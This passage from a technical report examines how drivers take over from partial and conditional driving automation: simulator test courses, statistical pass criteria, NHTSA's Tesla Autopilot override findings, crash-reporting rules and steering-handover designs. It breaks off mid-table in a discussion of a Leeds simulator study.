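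The planner also has an unfair advantage because it knows the position and speed of every vehicle at the moment of the request, while a person has to look up and find them. If it starts planning immediately, part of the gap between its performance and the driver's reflects the time the driver needs to see the traffic. Starting the planner at the driver's first input removes this delay from the comparison, which then measures how well the driver used the remaining time. Takeover time measures the delay separately.

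### A standard course of 12 takeovers

Two laboratories that use the same measure cannot compare their results if one tests on an empty road and the other on a busy one. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) therefore standardises the test situations. The name stands for perception, awareness, decision and action in automated driving. A German automotive research association funded the method, which is meant for comparing displays and warnings in a simulator while a system is still in development.

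The course has 12 two-kilometre sections on a three-lane motorway and takes about 15 minutes. In each section, the car drives itself at 100 km/h for around 45 seconds while the driver does another task. Then the takeover request sounds. In eight of the sections, a row of striped beacons also appears across the driver's lane 221 metres ahead, eight seconds before the car would reach it. The beacons and any traffic behind appear only at that moment, so glancing at the road earlier gives the driver no advantage.

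In eight sections, the driver has to change lanes, and these cover every combination of moving left or right, by one lane or two, with or without a faster car approaching in the lane they need. In the single-lane versions with traffic, that car is 20 metres behind and travelling at 113 km/h. If the driver keeps to 100 km/h, it draws level after about five and a half seconds, so the driver has to brake and let it pass. In the other four sections, nothing blocks the driver's lane and they should stay in it. A driver who has learned to change lanes at every request will get these wrong.

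Schömig and colleagues chose the versions after a preliminary study in which people rated how complex the situations were, and they set the recommended order after validation studies. These steps make the course a fairly even set of problems, but they do not show that drivers who do well on it will also do well on a real motorway. Schömig and colleagues say manufacturers should not use the course for final approval. When they tried to transfer it to a test track, the adjustments took a lot of effort and brought little benefit.

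The course is better for testing decisions than for testing the whole recovery. After the beacons, the driver has 479 metres of straight road, or about 17 seconds at 100 km/h, before the section ends. Drivers in the Leeds simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to settle in their lane, so many of them would still have been recovering when this section ended. Ben's belief that the automation had come back on would also be hard to detect, because the next section begins with the automation switching on.

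### Ten measures of the same takeovers

In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology applied ten measures to the same takeovers. Fifty-seven drivers each took over nine times in a simulator, with three levels of traffic and three levels of a memory task. Each takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have reached the site of a crash ahead. The drivers had to change lanes to pass it and then hand control back to the automation. The researchers kept 466 of the 513 takeovers after excluding early takeovers, forgotten button presses, incomplete questionnaires and equipment faults.

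Three of the ten measures were how long the driver took to look at the road, to press the button for manual mode, and to make their first deliberate input. Three were the driver's own ratings of risk, satisfaction and whether they had enough time. The remaining four were minimum time to collision, maximum steering angle, maximum acceleration and maximum deceleration.

The researchers then tried to predict each measure with a machine-learning model. They began with facts about the driver, such as age and driving experience, and tested whether adding situation awareness or *spare capacity* (the driver's ability minus the demands of the task) improved the predictions. They measured both with questionnaires and eye tracking. Adding situation awareness reduced the typical prediction error by about nine per cent for the button press and ten per cent for the first look at the road. For the first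 deliberate input, adding spare capacity helped more, reducing the error by 12 per cent.

The doctoral dissertation *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) also reports results for four driving measures. Using spare capacity as a predictor reduced the prediction error by 10 to 14 per cent for steering angle, acceleration and deceleration, but did not significantly improve the prediction of minimum time to collision. Situation awareness alone did not significantly improve the prediction of any of the four. The best predictor of a quick glance at the road is therefore not the best predictor of smooth driving, which is good evidence that one measure cannot replace the others.

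The models were still far from accurate. Even with spare capacity included, the typical error for maximum deceleration was 2.9 m/s², almost as much as Anna's entire braking. The largest improvements were in the drivers' own ratings, with a 26 per cent reduction for perceived risk. Some of this may be circular, because drivers rated their ability, the difficulty of the task and the risk after the same takeover, and someone who felt it had gone badly could have given poor marks on all three.

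Minimum time to collision can be misleading. Drivers who described themselves as reckless or angry when taking over tended to have longer minimum times, which would normally count as safer. Liang suggests that they may have slowed down immediately or acted without fully assessing the situation. Ben got his 4.7 seconds by acting without fully assessing the situation.

The dissertation also examines the *takeover buffer*, the time left in the time budget after the driver's first deliberate input. Buffers of about five to six seconds were associated with the best combination of safety and comfort. Everyone had a budget of seven seconds, so drivers with these buffers had taken over within about one to two seconds, and the result may simply mean that quick drivers did well. It does show that takeover time carries some information about quality when the situation and the warning are the same for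 everyone. Testing whether a driver who needs four seconds would do equally well with a budget of ten would require an experiment that varies the budget.

All four driving measures stopped at the lane change, so the study does not show whether drivers then settled in the new lane or knew the automation was off. In Ben's case, the recording would have ended before he began correcting his overshoot.

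### What 20 passes out of 20 prove

The RESPONSE 3 code of practice, an automotive guide to testing whether drivers can control assistance systems, gives manufacturers a rule for deciding whether a system is good enough. As Galaske and colleagues describe it, 20 ordinary drivers face the critical situation. The testers define failure in advance by objective criteria, such as hitting the obstacle or leaving the lane. The system passes only if none of the 20 drivers fails, and a pass supports a claim of 85 per cent controllability.

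The 85 per cent figure is based on the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all succeed. If a share p of all drivers would succeed, that chance is p²⁰, which equals five per cent when p is 0.05^(1/20), or 0.861. If fewer than 86.1 per cent of drivers could control the system, all 20 would succeed in fewer than one in 20 such tests. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is therefore 86.1 per cent.

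A single failure in the 20 trials changes the result considerably. The testers then need the chance of at most one failure, p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p), which falls to five per cent when p is 0.784.

| Drivers who succeed | Lower bound on the share of all drivers who would |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 86.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 78.4% |
| 29 of 30 | 85.1% |
| 59 of 59 | 95.0% |
| 299 of 299 | 99.0% |

With 19 successes out of 20, the test no longer supports the 85 per cent claim. A team that wants to allow one failure needs 30 drivers and has to decide this before the test. Adding ten drivers only after someone has failed gives the system a second chance to pass, which the calculation does not include. Repeating the whole test also gives it extra chances. A system that only 85 per cent of drivers can control has a 3.9 per cent chance of passing a single 20-driver test, but an 18 per cent chance of passing at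 least one of five.

Although every driver in the test succeeded, a bound of 86 per cent leaves open the possibility that about one driver in seven would be unable to control the system. The bound is not an estimate of the true share of drivers who can control it. A system that 95 per cent of drivers can control would still fail the test nearly two times out of three.

The calculation assumes that the 20 people are a random sample of the system's future users, but company employees or volunteers who enjoy new technology may do better than the public. The result also applies only to the chosen situation and definition of failure. For example, Ben passes if the testers count only collisions.

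### Repetition, simulators and rare failures

Asking each driver to take over many times produces more data, but drivers also learn what to expect. On the PADA-AD course, a request comes about every 75 seconds, so a driver soon expects beacons and knows to look for a car behind. Schömig and colleagues recommend using fewer scenarios if the first encounter matters most. Repetition affected the ratings of experts and beginners about equally in the BMW study, so experience with such tests does not prevent this effect. For a system that might request a takeover once a month, the first takeover in a test is the most realistic and should be reported separately.

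Repeated takeovers by the same drivers also provide less evidence than the same number of takeovers by different drivers. Suppose nobody had crashed in a data set the size of the Delft one, with 466 takeovers by 57 drivers. If the takeovers were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the crash rate would be 0.6 per cent. But if some drivers would always crash and others never would, the effective sample size would be 57, and the upper limit on the share of drivers who would always crash would be 5.1 per cent. Real drivers are probably somewhere between these two cases.

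The comparison that Pipkorn and colleagues cite suggests that takeovers may also be slower in simulators than on the road. In their review, Liang and colleagues report that takeovers took an average of 1.1 seconds in 1,143 cases from vehicle tests in California, compared with 2.7 seconds in 520 cases from the research literature. The gap is too large to attribute to simulators alone. People testing automated cars are often watching the road for trouble, while many participants in experiments are watching a film. A fair comparison would test the same drivers in both settings, with the same task and warning.

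Tests with a few dozen people are too small to measure how often rare severe failures happen. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 ends in a crash, researchers would need 2,995 independent takeovers without a crash. Even at one crash per 1,000 takeovers, a fleet with 10,000 takeovers a day would have ten crashes a day. Galaske and colleagues, citing Weitzel and Winner, say tests with ordinary drivers can realistically demonstrate controllability only up to about 90 per cent. Near misses are more common than crashes and can give an earlier warning, which is a good reason to keep the middle of the TOC scale instead of reducing results to pass or fail.

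### A test that continues until recovery is complete

The following protocol for simulator tests combines these methods. It is not an adopted standard, and nobody has validated it as a whole. Its time limits are based on judgement, and a pilot study should check them.

1. **Measure each driver's normal driving.** Each person drives the test road manually, including a bend, without any automation beforehand. The range of their lane position and steering gives the band for judging stability. Half the drivers do this before the takeover and half afterwards, so that practice doesn't favour either drive.

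2. **Stage one unexpected takeover.** The drivers are members of the public, and they have been doing something else for long enough to lose track of the traffic. The researchers fix the number of drivers and the definition of failure in advance.

3. **Keep recording after the obstacle.** The run continues until lane position and steering have stayed within the driver's own band for ten seconds, including the bend. If this has not happened within 60 seconds of the first input, the driver has not regained steady control in time. The limit allows for the 35 to 40 seconds in the Leeds experiment.

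4. **Then ask what the car is doing.** As soon as the car is steady, the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the display and asks which functions are on and what would happen if the driver let go of the wheel or pressed the brake. The experimenter checks the answers against the log. Each driver gets these questions only once, since asking can itself correct a mistake.

5. **Rate the driving separately.** Two trained raters, who do not know which version of the system they are watching, give each takeover a TOC rating from a video of the whole run. A planner's path shows whether any hard braking was necessary.

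6. **Require every part.** A driver passes if there was no danger to anyone (a TOC rating below 7), the car became steady in time and the answers were correct. The report gives the result for each part alongside the overall pass rate, and doesn't average them. Smooth steering cannot then make up for a false belief.

With 20 passes out of 20, the 86 per cent bound would apply to the complete recovery instead of just to avoiding the obstacle. Fewer systems would pass, because drivers could fail on any of the added requirements.

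Under this protocol, Anna's run ends 21 seconds after the request, when her car has been steady for ten seconds and she answers correctly. Ben's run ends at 26 seconds, and he fails because he forced another car to brake and because he says the automation is steering. If the left lane had been empty, he would still have lost marks for missing the mirror check, but he would have failed only because of his answers to the questions at the end.

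## What field reports show and what they leave out

Two million cars on public roads produce failures too rare to show up in a test with 20 drivers, but researchers can't pause a drive on those roads to ask drivers what they believe. Their findings also depend on what the car stored, what the manufacturer received and what people chose to report.

The best field evidence on unintended overrides comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot (EA22002). The investigation began with crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working. By June 2022, NHTSA had also looked closely at 191 crashes of various kinds. It closed the investigation in April 2024.

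### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied data logs, video from the cars' cameras, and data from event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed, braking and steering around a crash. For 510 later crashes, through August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some. When they had neither, they used Tesla's list of the material it held to decide how confident to be.

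| Category | Detailed set | Later set | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
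| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the top three rows. It set the other 489 aside, including 75 that involved Full Self-Driving Beta.

In most of the frontal crashes, the driver intervened too late or not at all. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could work out how long it had been in view. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where they could identify the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

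The override crashes happened because the driver intervened, apparently without realising it. In the slippery-road crashes, the car lost its grip while Autosteer was on, then usually left its lane almost as soon as lane centring stopped, so the driver had to take over a skidding car with little or no warning.

### How sure NHTSA was about the overrides

NHTSA described two patterns in the override crashes. In one, the driver pushed the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, and the car drifted out of its lane. In the other, repeated smaller inputs changed the car's direction. Most of these cars then ran off the road without hitting another vehicle. NHTSA said "almost all" of the 55 crashes in the detailed set came less than five seconds after the override, but the actual count was 43, or 78 per cent. The 55 crashes caused one injury.

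Logs do not record intentions or beliefs, so NHTSA wrote only that it "appeared" the driver "may have" deactivated Autosteer inadvertently or unknowingly.

"Inadvertently" and "unknowingly" describe different drivers. Someone who leans on the wheel by accident overrides the steering inadvertently, while a motorway driver who steers on purpose may cancel lane centring unknowingly. A third driver might fall asleep against the wheel and have no belief about which mode the car is in. Video of the road can show whether there was something to swerve around, but it cannot always distinguish these cases.

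The short interval before most of the crashes supports NHTSA's reading, since a driver who knows they are steering does not normally let the car leave the road within five seconds. But an unsteered car leaves its lane quickly whatever the driver believes, so the interval is weak evidence of how long the confusion would have lasted without a crash.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the case, omits the caution. It describes all 111 crashes as road departures in which the driver's inputs inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, although the evidence for 56 of them came mainly from Tesla's narratives. Such crashes made up 12 per cent of the detailed set and 11 per cent of the later one, and that similarity is mildly reassuring. It would be safer to say that 111 crashes fitted the pattern and that an unknown number of the drivers held a false belief.

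### Crashes that Tesla did not hear about

A Tesla can send crash data to the company only if it has a mobile connection and the crash has not damaged its antenna. NHTSA found that even then, Tesla mostly receives data only from crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States involve an airbag deployment. NHTSA also found crashes that happened with Autopilot on but for which the cars had sent Tesla no report.

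Reports sent only when an airbag deploys probably omit more override crashes than frontal ones, because scraping along a barrier may not set off an airbag. Suppose there are 200 override crashes and 100 frontal crashes, and airbags deploy in 10 per cent of the override crashes and 60 per cent of the frontal ones. The manufacturer would receive data on 20 override crashes and 60 frontal ones, and would conclude that frontal crashes were three times as common when they were actually half as common.

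The count of 111 such crashes is therefore probably too low, even if a few of them do not belong in it. Tesla's published crash rates have a similar weakness because they typically include only crashes that set off one of these devices.

### The comparison with other manufacturers

Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned learn about crashes mainly when customers file claims. Comparing crash counts would have made Tesla look worse partly because it collects more data, so NHTSA did not rely on that comparison. It examined how the crashes happened and compared the systems' designs, looking at how firmly each system controlled the car, where drivers could use it, what it could detect, how it kept drivers attentive, how easily it switched on and what the manufacturer called it.

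NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with few restrictions on using Autopilot. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas other manufacturers generally used words such as "assist".

Unlike the other systems tested, Autopilot also resisted a driver who tried to adjust the car's path by steering. It then switched Autosteer off instead of pausing it, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. A driver pushing against that resistance might turn the wheel too far when it gave way, although NHTSA does not report measuring this.

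This comparison shows that the designs differ, but not that the other cars crash less often after an override. Their manufacturers would be less likely to know about such crashes. Still, the other systems' automatic return to lane centring might plausibly have kept some of the 55 cars on the road, if it happened within a second or two.

### What Tesla has changed

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering every model with Autopilot, and NHTSA put the number of cars at just over two million. According to the closing summary, Tesla said the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Its remedy was to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion.

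Neither of NHTSA's closing documents mentions any change to the rule that steering cancels Autosteer and leaves cruise control on. A clearer warning could help a driver like the one on the motorway, who had several seconds to notice a grey icon. It would probably help less when a car reaches a barrier in four seconds while the driver is looking for something on the passenger seat. NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another, RQ24009, the same day to assess whether the remedy was effective.

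### What US crash reports record

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if an automated system of Level 2 or higher was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

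A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 car within five days of learning of it if someone dies or is taken to hospital, the car collides with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deploys. Operators of more automated vehicles must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle is towed away, and must report many less serious crashes monthly.

The 55 override crashes detailed in EA22002 caused only one injury, so few of the override crashes in that investigation would meet the injury criteria. A similar crash today would therefore be reported to NHTSA mainly if an airbag deployed.

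Because of the 30-second window, a company can't leave out a crash just because the automation switched off shortly before impact. The order also counts an attempt to switch the system on, even if the attempt failed. This is useful for studying confusion because it includes drivers who wrongly thought they had activated the system.

But the window groups very different events together. Consider four Level 2 cars that each hit a barrier hard enough to deploy an airbag:

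| What happened before the crash | Does the crash count? |
|---|---|
| Lane centring and cruise control were on until impact | Yes |
| Steering cancelled lane centring 20 seconds earlier, and cruise control stayed on | Yes |
| The driver switched everything off 20 seconds earlier and drove normally | Yes |
| Steering cancelled lane centring 40 seconds earlier, and cruise control stayed on | No |

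The last car is left out because the order defines cruise control alone as a Level 1 function. Its driver could have believed for all 40 seconds that the car was steering, perhaps while making small corrections that kept it in lane. The longest periods of confusion are therefore the most likely to be missing from the reports.

The coded fields give little detail about the sequence of events in crashes inside the window. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data from before the latest amendment, one field gives the highest level of automation active at any time in the window, and its only possible values are driver assistance, automated driving and unknown. This field would have the same value for the first three cars in the table.

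The company's written narrative could explain the difference, but the company can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential. NHTSA's guide for data users, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, says companies must pass on new information they receive but need not look for more. A driver's belief will therefore appear only if the driver mentions it and the company writes it down. The narrative and the coded fields can also disagree, as they did for Tesla's remote-operator crash in Austin in January 2026.

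According to the guide, the reports are not a representative sample of crashes, and companies do not have to say how many vehicles they have or how far these travel. In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA asks for approval to continue collecting the reports for three more years. The latest amendment cut the number of fields and duplicate reports, reducing the estimated work for companies from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The cuts are reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but the amendment did not add a record of the takeover.

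### What California changed in 2026

California used to require companies testing automated vehicles to report "disengagements". *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined these as cases where the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take immediate control. It did not cover Level 2 cars, so the reports never described drivers like the one on the motorway.

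California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced this requirement in new rules dated 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The old definition was worded more narrowly, but companies had to judge when safety required an intervention. A cautious company could therefore report more disengagements than a careless one and look less safe.

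Companies must now report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. The duties depend on the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. The California DMV also requires data on hard braking, immobilised vehicles, collisions and miles travelled. Researchers can use the mileage to calculate rates, which they can't do with the federal reports.

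The new definition excludes a takeover in which a test driver bumps the wheel and switches off a working system, because the driver was not responding to a failure. It is less clear whether the definition covers a driver who steps in when the system is working normally but misreads a row of cones. Both the old and new definitions concern why the human took control, and neither requires the driver to have recovered well or understood what the vehicle was still doing.

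### What aviation records

Airliners record much more than most cars do. A modern flight data recorder stores the pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces, and many of the automation's modes and settings. The cockpit voice recorder captures the pilots' speech and audible warnings. Investigators used these recordings to reconstruct the stabiliser's movement at Nagoya and the stall warnings on Air France 447 almost second by second.

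Flight recorders do not capture what pilots believe. Pilots may say what they think is happening, but they say less when they are busy, and airliners do not normally have a camera showing where the pilots are looking.

Many airlines analyse flight recorder data from routine flights, so they can find overrides that ended safely and count how often these happen. The data show what the pilots did but not always why, so the airline may have to ask them.

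Voluntary reporting fills part of this gap. In the United States, NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others describe incidents in confidence. A pilot can report misunderstanding an automation mode even if the flight landed normally and nobody else noticed. Confidentiality and some protection from penalties for unintentional violations encourage pilots to be candid.

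People choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often an error happens. The reporting system also removes identifying details, so researchers usually cannot match a published account to a flight recording. A pilot who remains confused may describe the wrong mode or see no reason to report anything.

| Source | Override | Functions left on | Person's belief | Outcome |
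|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA22002 detailed set | Yes, when logs are available | Yes, when logs are available | Inferred | Crashes only |
| US crash reports | If the narrative mentions it | Not reliably | If the narrative mentions it | Crashes above a threshold |
| California's new reports | Only takeovers prompted by a system failure | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition | Collisions, with mileage |
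| Flight recorders | Yes | Mostly | Only through words and actions | Safe and unsafe flights |
| Voluntary aviation reports | As the reporter remembers it | As the reporter understood it | Yes, from memory | Safe and unsafe flights |

### Crashes without a count of takeovers

The 111 override crashes cannot show how risky an override is, because nobody has published the number of overrides. If two million Teslas averaged one steering override a week for a year, there would be 104 million overrides and about one crash for every 940,000. If only one override in 100 was unintended, and all 111 crashes followed unintended overrides, there would be about one crash for every 9,400 unintended overrides. The weekly rate and the share of unintended overrides are both guesses.

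Designs are also harder to compare when reports leave out successful overrides. If one car has 20 crashes in two million overrides and another has ten in 500,000, the second has half as many crashes but twice the risk per override, so crash counts alone would wrongly rank it as safer.

Successful recoveries also help show what prevents crashes. If nine in ten drivers who crashed had not looked at the mode icon, that would be evidence that looking helps only if drivers who recovered had looked more often. Researchers therefore need the same record from a sample of uneventful overrides. Cars that log mode changes could count these overrides automatically, but researchers would still need to interview drivers to learn what they believed.

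### Who was in control at impact

Whether the automation was on at impact can be a poor indicator of what caused a crash. Fortune (2022) reported NHTSA's finding that, in 16 crashes involving emergency vehicles or road maintenance, Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before impact. A form that recorded only who was driving at impact would list many of these as manual driving, even though a driver can rarely see a hazard, decide what to do and act in less than a second.

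A crash within 30 seconds of automation use is not always the machine's fault. A driver who takes over deliberately, drives normally for 25 seconds and then runs a red light has probably made an ordinary driving error. Investigators need to know how long before the crash each automated function last changed state, how it changed and whether the driver could still have avoided the crash. In the override cases, NHTSA identified the driver's disengagement, together with the design of Autopilot, as the key contributor.

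A log can also make a driver seem more attentive than they were. In its earlier review of 11 crashes, NHTSA found that nine cars had given no alert about the driver's engagement until the final minute before the crash. Most of the drivers appeared to meet the car's hands-on-wheel requirement, but a driver can do that without watching the road or knowing what the car is doing.

### When the outcome changes the story

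People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A driver who has hit a barrier may remember sensing a problem earlier than they did. An investigator who knows about the crash may see a grey icon as an obvious warning, even though the driver had good reason to ignore it. A driver may also have legal or financial reasons to blame the car, and the manufacturer may have similar reasons to blame the driver.

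An honest account can still be wrong about what the machine did. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11584636* reproduces an unverified complaint from the owner of a 2022 Tesla Model Y. The owner reported that the car veered left and brushed the central divider as they reached for a bag, and described about seven seconds of "wrestling with the Autopilot system".

Two explanations fit the complaint. Autopilot may have steered towards the divider and resisted the owner's correction, or the owner may have moved the wheel while reaching, which would have cancelled Autosteer, and then struggled with the swerve. The owner saved four videos, but these might show only the car's path. A log of steering force and Autosteer's status would be the best way to decide between the two.

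### Reconstructing one event

This invented event shows how investigators could combine such records. A car that follows the cancel rule is travelling at 30 metres a second, with a barrier 1.5 metres beyond the lane line. The car keeps a detailed log, and a cabin camera records pictures and sound. Investigators interview the driver two days later, before showing them any of these records.

Investigators first need to put the records on the same clock. They can do this using the impact, which appears as a jolt in the log and a noise on the video. If the log gives it as 14:07:28.9 and the video as 14:07:31.2, they subtract 2.3 seconds from every video time. If the log stored only one reading a second, they would also have to allow for an error of up to a second, which could change the order of events. They then set time zero at the override.

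| Time | Log | Video and sound | Driver's later account |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 s | Lane centring and cruise control are on | The driver reaches for a bag, with one hand on the wheel | "I was getting my bag" |
| 0.0 s | Steering force cancels lane centring. Cruise control stays on | A chime sounds while the driver looks at the bag | Remembers no chime |
| 1.2 s | There is no force on the wheel | The driver opens the bag with both hands | "Autopilot was driving" |
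| 1.7 s | Speed is unchanged | The car reaches the lane line | Did not notice |
| 3.8 s | No driver input | The driver looks up and says "Why isn't it steering?" | Does not remember speaking |
| 4.3 s | The driver steers away and brakes, cancelling cruise control | Both hands are on the wheel | "I fought it for ages" |
| 4.6 s | The car records a jolt | The car scrapes the barrier | "It drove me into the wall" |

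The log is the best evidence of what the machine was doing, but investigators have to grade each claim about what the driver believed separately. A claim gets a high grade if something the driver did or said at the time fits the belief and is hard to explain otherwise. It gets a medium grade if the behaviour fits but has another plausible explanation, and a low grade if the only evidence is what the driver said afterwards.

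| Claim | Evidence and alternatives | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.2 to 3.8 seconds, the driver thought the car was steering | The driver let go of the wheel and was then surprised that the car was not steering | High |
| The driver did not notice the chime | There was no visible reaction, but the driver may have heard it and mistaken it for a phone | Medium |
| The driver did not know that steering cancels lane centring | The driver says so now, but may have known the rule and not felt the push | Low |
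| The driver knew that cruise control was still on | None of the records bears on this | No grade |
| Just before impact, the driver thought Autopilot was steering into the barrier | The remark at 3.8 seconds points the other way | Contradicted |

The driver probably came to believe the last claim after the crash, when "it drove me into the wall" seemed to explain what had happened. The driver recalled fighting the car for "ages", but in the log this lasted 0.3 seconds. None of this means the driver is lying, and the interview is still useful because it prompted the investigators to ask about the chime and the rule.

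To reduce hindsight bias, the investigators could give a colleague only the records up to 3.8 seconds, without saying how the event ended, and ask for separate grades. If the colleague thinks the driver might have been steering with a knee, the investigators should check the video for that before keeping the high grade.

### The minimum a report would need

The following list is based on the gaps described above and is not an official form. It would apply to uneventful takeovers as well as crashes.

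| Data | Minimum fields |
|---|---|
| Start of the takeover | Time, what prompted it, which control the person used and how hard |
| Machine state | Each function's status before and after the takeover and at the outcome, with the time of every change |
| Remaining effects | Stored settings and pending actions |
| Signals to the person | Every relevant message, icon and sound, with start and end times |
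| Recovery | First effective input, return to steady control and any further intervention |
| Belief | The person's answer about each function, how sure they were, when somebody asked and what they had already seen or heard about the event |
| Outcome | Safe recovery, near miss or crash, with any damage or injuries |
| Exposure | Number of takeovers of the same kind and distance travelled |
| Evidence | Which logs and recordings exist, their clock errors and what is missing |

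Collecting every data field for every takeover would be impractical, and cabin recordings would raise privacy concerns. A manufacturer could count all takeovers automatically, keep detailed logs for a random sample of them, regardless of outcome, and interview some of the drivers involved within a day. It should then add all known crashes as a separate group. Researchers could then compare drivers who crashed with drivers who made the same override and recovered.

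## Design and training that improve recovery

In NHTSA's 111 override crashes, the driver's steering switched off lane centring, which did not come back on by itself. Carmakers can change what an override switches off, release the steering gradually, check that the driver is ready, or show more clearly which functions are still on. Airlines and licensing authorities can also train the people who take control.

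### What an override should switch off

The simplest rule is that any override switches everything off. Drivers need to remember only that touching a control means they are driving, and the car reminds them by slowing when cruise control stops. But they lose all support in the middle of a manoeuvre. If an electric car slows at 2 m/s² with nobody pressing the accelerator, it loses 6 m/s in three seconds, and a lorry travelling behind at a steady speed gets nine metres closer. In an aircraft, the rule would also have to cover settings that remain after the automation is off. The crew at Nagoya switched off both autopilots, but the stabiliser was still set for a steep climb.

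Cancelling only the function that the driver has overridden avoids the slowing, but the driver has to know which functions remain on, and a survey by Kim and colleagues suggests that many would not. They propose that carmakers all use the same logic, which would at least give drivers one rule to learn. When only the automated steering has been cancelled, the most dangerous mistake is to wait for it to come back.

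Suspending a function such as lane centring and resuming it later prevents that mistake, because the function returns even if the driver has forgotten about it. Drivers who don't notice its return may push against it, but they can overpower it, so this is less dangerous than leaving the car unsteered. This approach still doesn't work for drivers who are deliberately keeping to one side of the lane or have touched the brake, so the car needs to signal when lane centring returns and when it won't.

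Many owners already assume that lane centring stays on when they steer. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars with partial automation. They asked about *cooperative steering*, in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems worked this way and Tesla's and General Motors' did not, but most owners in every group thought theirs did. Most Ford and Nissan owners were right, though perhaps only because their cars happened to work the way people assume. A Tesla owner with the same belief could end up like the motorway driver.

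Mueller and colleagues also showed the owners videos of driving situations. Those with cooperative systems were more inclined to steer towards the side of the lane in every situation, and to keep their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was alongside. Mueller and colleagues suggest that cooperative steering may help keep drivers engaged. This is plausible, but the owners were reporting what they would want to do, and people who like to steer may prefer cars that let them. The survey also provides little evidence on whether systems should cancel or suspend, because a system that pauses while the driver steers is not cooperative under this definition either.

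None of these studies put the same drivers through the same swerve under each rule. For partial automation, suspending and resuming seems the better response to a small steering correction, because it is closer to what owners expect and the typical mistake is milder. Cancelling everything makes more sense after conditional automation, because a driver who has been watching a film would have trouble keeping track of which functions are still on.

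### Releasing the steering gradually

Even drivers who know they are steering may steer badly at first. Maggi's doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (2022), tested whether a car should keep helping for a few seconds after the driver takes over.

Sixteen people used a desktop motorway simulator. While the car drove itself at up to 70 mph, they played a search game on a laptop for about five minutes. In half the trials, a recorded voice then prompted them to take over. In the other half, they had to take over unprompted after completing 280 searches. They took back the steering by putting their hands on the wheel and pressing a button. Cruise control stayed on throughout.

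The car then either faded out its steering within about a second, kept steering strongly, or pushed on the wheel only when it was about to leave its lane. After 2, 7 or 15 seconds, the driver got a message to change lanes, sometimes with another vehicle in the blind spot. In some trials the wheel resisted a turn towards that vehicle.

Drivers took 9.5 seconds on average to ask for control when they had to decide for themselves, compared with 5.0 seconds when the car asked them to take over. They also resisted strong assistance more when the decision was theirs, with steering effort 46 per cent higher. With weak assistance or none, steering effort did not differ significantly between the two cases. Maggi concludes that a car should assist drivers after its own requests, but should give them little help when they have chosen to take over.

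The steering data support that advice. The thesis also claims that reducing drivers' authority made them less comfortable when they had initiated the takeover, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average comfort was 6.4 out of 10 when the driver initiated the takeover and 6.7 when the car did, which is not a significant difference.

Help with lane keeping did not prepare people for the lane change. In the trials where the car had requested the takeover, the crash rate was 46.9 per cent when the lane change came after two seconds, 40.6 per cent after seven and 16.6 per cent after 15. The type of steering help made no clear difference, and some trials had no help, so the crash rate probably fell because people had more time. The simulator had no side mirrors, which must have made crashes more likely.

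In a second experiment, 18 people drove a more realistic simulator built around a Jaguar cab. For ten seconds after they took over, the steering help switched on and off repeatedly. Maggi hoped that uncertainty about who was steering would make drivers engage sooner. The table shows the drivers' average steering effort.

| Time after the driver asked for control | Driver initiated the takeover (Nm/s) | Car requested the takeover (Nm/s) |
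|---|---|---|
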